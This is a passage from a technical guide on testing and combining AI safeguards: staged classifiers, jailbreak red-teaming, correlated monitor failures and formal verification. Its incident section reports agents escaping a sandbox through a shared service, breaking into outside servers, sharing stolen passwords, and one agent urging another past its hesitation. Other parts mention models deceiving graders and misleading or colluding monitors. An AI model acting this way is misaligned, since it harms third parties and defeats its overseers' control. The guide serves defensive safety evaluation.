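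Testers need to measure each stage on the cases that the earlier stages pass on, since those may be easier or harder than the original set. They should also send planted cases through the whole process, because reviewers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts out of habit. Reviewers should not be told about these tests, since they would read more carefully than usual if they knew.

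Checking in stages works best when the first check takes little compute and is deliberately oversensitive. A false alarm only leads to another check, so the developer can set a low threshold for flagging and miss few true cases. Anthropic uses this arrangement in its classifiers for weapons-related misuse.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier here is a model that reads text and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to stop a chatbot from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They built the classifiers in four steps.

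1. They wrote a constitution, a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model wrote requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software varied these examples, for instance by translating them, rewording them or adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. The team trained one classifier to check requests and another to check the answer as the model writes it, so that the system can stop an answer partway through.

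They focused on universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on most of the questions in a field. A non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon, so a single success matters less.

The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 of them spent about 4,700 hours in total actively taking part. It offered up to $15,000 for a technique that drew answers to ten test questions. None of the 113 reports described a technique that drew all ten answers with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

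One report that at first looked like a complete success depended on an error in how the team had installed the system. This is a good reason to test the finished product as well as the classifier. Many of the highest-scoring reports also exploited the automated grader with long answers that earned points without being especially useful.

A later version was much more practical. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations (about 19 conversations) and added 23.7% to computing costs. The chatbot stopped more than 95% of 5,681 artificial jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data, compared with 14% without the safeguard.

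The 95% includes attempts that the chatbot would have refused anyway. Nearly 6% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded (86% of the total) might still get through, so the result could not support the 1-in-100 miss rate in the invented developer's weapon entry. The result also comes from automated tests. The people who spent 4,700 hours attacking the prototype did not attack this version, so the paper does not show that a single system had both the prototype's resistance and the later version's low refusal rate. Anthropic has since said that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

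A miss rate for single answers can overstate the danger, though. In the best result across all of one person's reports, the prototype gave fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues use this in a simple model where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The attacker would get detailed answers for all steps of a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and an attacker who gets partial answers might fill in the rest from elsewhere. Still, the model gives the developer an explicit reason to lower the last factor in its risk formula, the chance that a missed action causes the harm.

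### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, redesigned the system after further tests exposed weaknesses in the first one. The new classifiers evaluate each answer together with its request. The first check takes very little compute, reusing calculations the chatbot has already made. It runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to determine whether to refuse.

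In a month-long shadow deployment, the classifiers scored real traffic without acting on it. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, about one in 110 of those that the first check escalated. At that rate, a billion queries would still lead to 500,000 refusals.

Red-teamers tried to get each of four designs to answer eight questions. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

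| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with the cheap first check | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

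The new design clearly uses much less compute, but its refusal rate improved less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In their own comparison, though, the first-generation design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

The evidence that the new system is more robust is promising but thin. If it were no better than the first-generation system and attempts were independent, red-teamers would find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Some of the questions and payments also differed between rounds. Developers can't use these rates as miss rates, because they measure how often attackers find a way through the safeguards, not how often they reuse it afterwards.

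The result also depends on who is looking for jailbreaks. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the final system, the paper reports about 1,736 hours of red-teaming without finding a universal jailbreak. A developer relying on this figure should ask whether the red-teamers were as skilled as the attackers it is worried about.

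### The UK AI Security Institute's procedure

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* turns tests like these into a general procedure, with a template of questions for developers. The institute's accompanying article, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sets out five steps.

1. **State the requirements.** The developer says what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
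2. **List the safeguards.** System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards keep attackers from using it at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.
3. **Collect evidence that they are sufficient.** This can include red-teaming of single safeguards or the whole set, tests on existing collections of prompts, and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
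4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was good enough at release.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The developer writes down its justification, shares it with relevant outsiders for criticism and, where possible, publishes a redacted version.

Writing the requirement first makes it harder to choose a convenient standard after seeing the results. For the weapon entry, the invented developer might require that a determined person without training in biology, working with freely available tools, get fewer than one useful answer in 100 past the output filter. Testers would then know whom to recruit and how many cases to prepare. But the five steps don't specify the number, so a developer could follow all of them with a weak requirement and pass.

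*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, by the AI Security Institute and its collaborators, describes one way to connect the tests to a level of risk. Red-teamers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past each safeguard, and the developer combines these estimates to work out how much the safeguards slow attackers down overall. A model of the threat then converts that delay into expected harm, using estimates of how many people would try and how many would give up. This conversion relies on judgements about how persistent attackers are, which safeguard tests cannot check.

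The developer can use the same approach to track risk after release, for example through a continuing bounty programme. If attackers start to need less effort than the developer assumed, it can strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model before the estimated risk exceeds its limit.

AISI wrote the procedure for misuse, so it barely covers accidents such as the bank agent's. The developer could adapt it by describing situations instead of attackers. It might require that, when an engineer has loaded the wrong credentials, the monitor halt 999 in 1,000 deletions before the agent reaches the backups. The developer would then plant nearly 3,000 varied cases, time each halt, and repeat the test whenever the agent gains a new tool.

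## Combining safeguards whose failures may be linked

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and each misses one harmful action in 100. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same action once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). In the running example, the model begins 100 catastrophic actions a year, so 0.0001 a year would get through, a hundredth of the developer's limit. Assuming independence also reduces the testing needed. About 300 cases without a miss can support a 1% miss rate for each safeguard, whereas testing the one-in-a-million rate directly would take about 3 million cases.

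Safeguards fail independently if an action that one misses is no more likely than other actions to get past the next. In practice, an action that one safeguard misses is often much more likely to get past the next.

### Conditional miss rates

The correct formula multiplies conditional miss rates:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Here m₁ is the share of harmful actions that the first safeguard misses, m₂ is the share of those that the second also misses, and m₃ is the share of those missed by both that the third also misses.

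Suppose testers plant 10,000 harmful deletions and test three safeguards on them separately: a command monitor, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, and a human reviewer. Each misses 100, or 1%. If these failures were independent, all three safeguards would miss the same deletion 0.0001% of the time. But the reasoning monitor misses 40 of the 100 that got past the command monitor, and the reviewer misses 20 of those 40. All three therefore miss 0.2% of the deletions, which is 2,000 times the independent estimate. Testers couldn't detect this from the three separate miss rates, even though each is correct.

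Measuring m₂ takes many cases. To show that the reasoning monitor misses fewer than 1% of the actions that get past the command monitor, testers need 299 such actions without a miss. If the command monitor misses only one in 100, they must plant about 30,000 actions to get 299 that pass it. They can save effort by searching for actions that the command monitor misses, but a search finds some kinds more easily than others, so the sample may not be representative. An agent may also try a different route after a safeguard stops it, and later safeguards will then face actions that the testers did not plant.

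### One cause behind several failures

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several safeguards fail together. For example, three monitors that run on the same server all stop when the server does. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

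The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate the effect. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that defeats all of them, and that the rest are independent. For three safeguards that each have a miss rate of m,

joint miss rate ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)³

With m at 1% and β at 10%, this gives 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the estimate that assumes independent failures. In the running example, that would mean 0.1 catastrophes a year, ten times the limit. Almost all of the risk comes from the shared cause, so adding more safeguards of the same kind would barely reduce it.

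| Safeguards | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Three that each miss 1%, all failures independent | 1 in a million |
| Three that each miss 1%, 10% of failures share a cause | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten that each miss 1%, 10% of failures share a cause | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three that each miss 0.1%, 10% of failures share a cause | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three that each miss 1%, 1% of failures share a cause | 1 in 10,000 |

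The model is crude because a real cause may disable only two safeguards out of three. Developers also seldom know β, but even a rough value is better than leaving it out, which amounts to assuming it is zero. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly linked.

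### Cases that are hard for every safeguard

Safeguards can also fail together when they share no equipment and nothing has broken, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. In the 1980s, Eckhardt and Lee developed a mathematical model of this for software, in which cases vary in difficulty but the safeguards fail independently on any given case.

Suppose two safeguards each miss 0.1% of ordinary cases and 90.1% of the hardest 1%.

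| Kind of case | Share of harmful actions | Missed by each safeguard | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hardest | 1% | 90.1% | 81.2% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 0.81% |

Each safeguard misses 1% of cases on average, so if their failures were independent, both would miss 0.01%. The true figure is 0.81%, which is 81 times higher, because nearly everything that gets past one safeguard is a hard case, and the other misses most of those too. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate only to 0.73%.

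More generally, if m(x) is the miss rate for case x,

joint miss rate of two safeguards = average of m(x)² = (average of m(x))² + variance of m(x)

The first term on the right is the independent estimate, and the variance measures how much difficulty varies between cases. When the same cases are hard for both safeguards, the safeguards therefore fail together more often than the independent estimate implies, unless every case is equally hard.

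Rare failures may be mostly hard cases, because developers find and train away the ones that are easy to recognise. The failures that remain tend to be ones that training and testing did not cover. If developers build their safeguards from the same known examples, the safeguards will have the same gaps. Circumstances that mislead the model, such as a live database named as if it were a test copy, can also mislead every monitor that sees them. Attackers make this worse by looking for whatever gets past every safeguard. If half of all harmful actions were of the hardest kind, 41% of the total would get past both safeguards.

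### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers have long duplicated hardware to make it more reliable, because separate parts usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design faults in software need not be independent in this way. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Supporters of this method hoped that faults in the different versions would be independent.

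Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work together. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

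Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 of the million tests, when fewer than one would be expected. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one program from California failed all of those too. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual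 mistakes and leaves the common ones.

The experiment covered a single problem and short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. The researchers had concluded only that a multi-version system may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independent failures suggests, not that multiple versions are useless.

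Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made code cheap enough for people to start experimenting with this again. If the same model writes every version, they may all contain the mistakes the model tends to make.

### Links between AI safeguards

AI safeguards can share causes of failure that are hard to see from a diagram of the system, such as their training. Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven techniques for making models safe. Feedback from human raters, feedback from another model, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one are all easy to add to current training methods. But these three techniques are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that learns early in training to pretend to be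 safe. Dangerous generalisation, in which a model behaves well in training and badly in new situations, could defeat six of the seven techniques.

This analysis is theoretical and contains no measured correlations. It covers training methods but not monitors or sandboxes. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition without failing in the same session, so the overlap is a reason to investigate but does not give a value for β.

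*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* tested three guardrails on 30 cases, and all three failed when the danger lay in the surroundings. If their failures were independent, their individual miss rates across all 30 cases would predict about 17 cases missed by all three. The actual number was 24. Because the cases were chosen to expose this shared blind spot, the result shows how such a blind spot works but not how common it is.

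A monitor built from the same model as the agent may misread a situation in the same way. An agent's written reasoning can mislead even a different model, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. A monitor could also collude, deliberately letting another model's actions pass.

These links may become more important. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that models inside AI companies already help to develop and monitor their successors. A flaw in one model could then weaken both the next model and the system that checks it.

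Several monitors may also depend on the model's reasoning being readable. In its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. But if later models reveal less, as Astra does, every monitor that reads the reasoning could become less sensitive at once, even if the monitors come from different companies.

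### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit security weaknesses. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and others used GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI relied mainly on containment. Its first public account (OpenAI, 2026) described the test environment as highly isolated. Each run had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and agents installed software through a shared internal service that fetched it. The company also had network controls, security monitoring and staff on call.

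OpenAI had relaxed other protections for the test. The models were less likely than usual to refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products to measure the models' full abilities. The test also lacked the products' standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI monitored some models' reasoning, but not in all research work. Testing without production safeguards therefore removed several layers of protection at once, leaving the remaining layers to contain models that were trying to break into systems.

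The shared software service then became a common cause of failure. It was meant to be harmless, but agents used it in May to leave notes for one another and later to reach the internet. The barrier between agents and the barrier between them and the outside world look separate, but both had depended on this service.

Staff had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the service, but the response leaders did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI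 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took four private code repositories while looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

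The agents' failures were also linked to one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. When one agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts, it posted them for the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes an agent that paused because it recognised that it would be running unauthorised code on someone else's system. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A failure rate measured on isolated sessions would be a poor guide here, because one agent's discovery raised the chance of failure in many other sessions.

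OpenAI concluded that a system's security should not depend on any single sandbox, network control or supporting service. In its technical report, it calls for several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. It now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure.

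OpenAI also argues that its production safeguards would have caught the behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, its product software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI knew by then what to look for, as it did in its replay of the incident. A developer also cannot simply multiply these results together, because the reviewer might do worse on the dangerous actions that remain after the hundredfold reduction.

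### Choosing safeguards that fail differently

Adding a weak safeguard can help more than adding a strong one if it fails on different cases from the existing ones. The two safeguards together miss 0.81% of harmful actions. Adding a third with the same weakness and a 1% miss rate reduces this to 0.73%. Adding one that misses 20% of harmful actions, whether they are hard or ordinary for the other two, reduces it to 0.16%. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that resemble existing methods.

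Two safeguards can do better than independence predicts if they struggle with different cases. If the two original safeguards each struggled with a different 1% of cases, both would miss only about 1 case in 50,000, a fifth of the rate expected if their failures were independent. But Knight and Leveson's experiment with students shows that having separate teams build the safeguards is not enough to achieve this. The developer has a better chance if the safeguards use different evidence. For example, one monitor might read the agent's reasoning while another sees only its commands and a record of which databases are live.

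Engineers can also design a system to stop when its safeguards disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separate programs and turned the signals red if the programs' results differed. For a coding agent, either monitor could pause the session. This causes more false alarms, and it doesn't help when both monitors make the same mistake.

### Physical limits

Some safeguards work without having to recognise danger. If the bank keeps a copy of its records on a drive disconnected from every network, the agent cannot delete that copy, however convincing its reasons are. A limit like this works equally well in ordinary and hard cases, so it is especially valuable against rare, severe failures.

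The developer still has to check that the limit works. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a service that did. Testers should trace every indirect route, including shared passwords and services that nobody thinks of as part of the boundary. They should also check who can change the limit. Strict isolation can keep agents from doing useful work, which often requires installing software or fetching data.

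### Testing safeguards together

Testers should run the same planted cases through every safeguard and record which ones each safeguard misses. This can reveal shared misses long before any case gets past all the safeguards. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of 10,000 cases. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to miss about one of the same cases. If they both miss the same 30, their failures are clearly linked, and testers can read those 30 cases to find out why.

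To look for common causes of failure, testers can also disable one component at a time, such as a login system or a logging service, and see which safeguards stop working. They need to repeat this work because safeguards can lose their independence without anyone intending it. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

### Assuming some dependence

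Even good joint tests cannot establish that very rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

A developer can therefore assume a level of dependence and state it. The most cautious choice is to count only the best safeguard, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed that safeguard's own. For three safeguards that each miss 1%, this gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 100, compared with 1 in a million if they are independent. A β of 10% gives a rate between the two, but the developer should be prepared to defend that judgement and should raise β if the safeguards share a model, a data source or a service.

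Assuming that safeguards fail independently can change the budget considerably. The bank entry requires the command monitor and the read-only backups to have a joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000. If each fails independently 3% of the time, they just meet this requirement. If 10% of their failures share a cause, such as a stolen administrator password that disables both, the joint miss rate rises to about 1 in 270. The agent's highest acceptable failure rate then falls from 1 in 10 million exposed sessions to about 1 in 37 million.

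## Proving limits on behaviour instead of sampling it

However many cases testers sample, they can't show that a failure never happens. Formal verification sometimes can, because it replaces the sample with a mathematical proof. It needs a specification, which states exactly what must hold, and a mathematical description of the system, which engineers also call a model. The proof then covers every permitted input:

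for every x in X, f(x) is in S

Here X is the set of permitted inputs, f is the system and S is the set of acceptable outputs. A single counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output is outside S, refutes the claim, even if no user would ever type it. The proof doesn't require knowing how often each input occurs, which testers seldom know for rare situations. It applies to the real product only if X, f and S match that product.

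### Carrying bounds through a small network

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with inputs a and b, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Each input can be any number from 0 to 1, and the specification is that y never exceeds 1.2. A verifier can't check infinitely many inputs one at a time, so it passes the whole range through the network at once.

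1. a + b lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. a + b − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The output can never leave this range, but the range is too wide to prove the limit. For y to reach 2, a + b would have to be 2 in the first neuron and at most 1 in the second. The interval calculation allows this impossible combination because it doesn't account for both neurons having the same inputs.

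A zonotope keeps some of that information. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026)

 describes, it writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. With a = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and b = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, the sum 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ appears in both neurons, and part of it cancels in the subtraction. The rest doesn't cancel, because the second neuron may be on or off and one formula has to cover both cases. The worked example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* handles this step by over-approximating the neuron, which here adds a third unknown:

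h₂ = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

y = 0.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃

This puts y between 0 and 1.5, a tighter range, but its upper bound is still above 1.2. The verifier can finish the proof by splitting the problem into two cases, with the second neuron off or on. If it is off, a + b is at most 1, and y = a + b. If it is on, y = (a + b) − (a + b − 1) = 1. In both cases y is at most 1, so the specification holds.

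This method of splitting a problem and bounding each part is called branch and bound. One undecided neuron gives two cases, but 300 could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of these cases because the bounds usually show whether a neuron is on or off.

Depth makes this harder because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before. The intervals in the example were three times too wide. If every layer had the same effect, ten layers would make them about 59,000 times too wide. Wide layers also make it harder, because a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs, each uncertain by 0.01, can be uncertain by 10. Looser bounds leave more neurons undecided, which multiplies the cases to check.

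### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

An annual competition gives verification tools the same networks, specifications and time limits. In the latest round, 13 tools took part and the main track had 24 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with straight-line upper and lower bounds on each neuron. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

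| Network | Parameters | What the tool had to prove | α,β-CROWN's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the right class | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys set rules across ranges of aircraft states | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image leave its label unchanged | 123 proved, 77 undecided |
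| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Small changes to an image leave its label unchanged | 18 proved |

The aircraft problems originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16 but were harder to verify. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The organisers had also removed images that a simple method could verify from the transformer problem set, so the two rows are not directly comparable. Within one design, size can matter a good deal. Given 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of problems for one image classifier and 14.3% for a wider version. For another pair,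 trained to withstand larger changes, widening made almost no difference.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample. The winner received one such penalty. Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer problems. But almost none of those problems had a known counterexample, so a faulty tool that always returned "proved" would also have scored 200, and ACT gave wrong answers on other problems. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

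Proving limits on behaviour is much harder for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, predicts the same next token when its numerical input changes slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. It relies on a safety multiplier that the researchers chose by checking for wrong certificates, so even these results may not be full proofs. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, and an agent's session may contain thousands of tokens.

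### Why "never assists a catastrophe" resists specification

A faster verifier would still need a specification. In the image problems, this is a set of inequalities stating that if every pixel stays within given limits, the score for "stop sign" stays above all the others. "Never assists a catastrophe" can't be written this way, because whether an answer assists one depends on facts outside the text. The same explanation of how a virus spreads can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. An attacker can also collect harmless-looking pieces in separate sessions, and the harm may follow months later.

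A developer could use a classifier to define harm and prove that the model never produces text the classifier scores as harmful. The classifier's mistakes would all carry over to the proof, which could hold even for a model that had learned to phrase dangerous answers in ways the classifier misses. A narrow rule such as "never output this exact password" is easy to state, but it permits the password spelled backwards. A very broad rule forbids too much, and a model could satisfy it by never answering.

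The sentence classifier in the competition has a smaller version of the problem. A separate language model first turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools verified only the small network that read those numbers. A new rewording of a sentence may fall outside the box, in which case the proof would not cover it. A counterexample inside the box may also not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

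### Statistical certificates for language models

Some researchers offer statistical rather than logical certificates for language models. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) certifies how often a model responds without bias to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The researchers define a distribution of prompts by adding prefixes, such as random tokens or mixtures of known jailbreaks, to a given set. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) certifies how often a model gives catastrophic answers over a distribution of conversations, each built as a random walk through a network of related queries.

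Both methods sample from the stated distribution, grade the results and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of the behaviour, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method. If 2 of 100 sampled conversations were harmful, the interval would run from about 0.2% to 7%.

When a sample contains no failures, the rule of three approximates the exact one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. The certificate makes the distribution and the confidence level explicit but doesn't make rare failures easier to detect. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* criticises both studies for guarantees that lack resolution in the tail.

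Such a certificate bounds the rate of a behaviour but can't prove that the behaviour is absent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when no sample is harmful, the lower bound is zero. The upper bound stays above zero however many harmless samples are drawn. These certificates are more useful for showing that a model is unsafe, because a high lower bound is evidence of frequent failure. Wang and colleagues certified a lower bound of 70% on the failure rate for their worst model and distribution.

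For a single prompt, a verifier can compute deterministic bounds, which need no confidence level, by adding up the exact probabilities of the answers it has examined and treating the remainder as unknown. If answers worth 90% of the probability are safe, 4% are harmful and 6% are unexamined, the probability of eliciting a harmful answer must lie between 4% and 10%. *BEAVER* (2025) computes these bounds for each prompt, then samples prompts to make a statistical claim about a distribution of them, which does need a confidence level. In its privacy test, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence.

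Certificates weaken quickly over long conversations because the simplest bound multiplies the guarantees for each turn. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping similar conversation states and bounding the movement between groups.

Certificates can also cover safeguards. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the share of attacks a guardrail misses, using data kept separate from the data used to generate the guardrail's instructions. The bound assumes that the sampled attacks are independent draws from the distribution the certificate covers, so it may not hold against real attackers, who have an incentive to choose attacks outside that distribution.

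A change of distribution can cause many errors even without an attacker. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studied when small models should answer and when they should defer. The researchers set confidence thresholds on one collection of questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 20%, and applied them to another. Two of the five models were then wrong on about half of the questions they did not defer. Not all of those thresholds had been certified on the first collection, so the result illustrates the danger of moving a threshold but does not measure how often certificates fail.

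### Verifying the surroundings

A developer can leave the model unverified and prove properties of the software around it. A permission system determines which files, databases or accounts the agent may use. An isolation kernel keeps programs apart and controls the channels between them. An action checker compares each proposed action with a rule before the action takes effect. These are ordinary programs, often small, with rules engineers can write down precisely. The proof can treat the language model as a source of arbitrary output, so it doesn't depend on the model's size or training.

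In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that about 8,700 lines of C code in an operating-system kernel do what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing the tools, and assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct.

### A rule that blocks unauthorised payments

In the running example, the payments agent has no safeguard yet. Suppose the developer takes away the agent's direct access to the bank and makes it send requests to a small program, the gateway, which holds the only payment key. Finance staff keep a register of approvals that the agent can't change. Each approval names a payee and a maximum amount, and can be used for only one payment.

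The gateway pays a request only if the register contains an unused approval for the same payee and at least the requested amount, and it marks the approval as used in the same indivisible step.

The claim to prove is that every payment corresponds to its own approval, whatever the agent requests. The proof works by induction on the number of requests:

1. Before the first request there are no payments, so the claim holds.
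2. Suppose it holds after some number of requests, and another arrives. If the gateway finds no matching approval, it pays nothing and the claim still holds.
3. If it finds one, it adds one payment and uses up one approval. No earlier payment used that approval, so the claim holds again.

The claim therefore holds after any number of requests. Suppose staff have approved $12,000 for a paper supplier, and a forged email persuades the agent to send that sum to a thief's account. The gateway rejects the request because the payee doesn't match the approval, and will do so however many times the agent tries. If the agent tries to pay the supplier twice, the gateway rejects the second payment because the approval has already been used. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's failure rate, so it holds even if that rate is 100%.

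Finding the approval and marking it as used must be one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the gateway could both find the approval before either marked it, and both would pay. A proof that assumed the gateway handles one request at a time could be correct in every line and still not cover this case.

### What the rule leaves open

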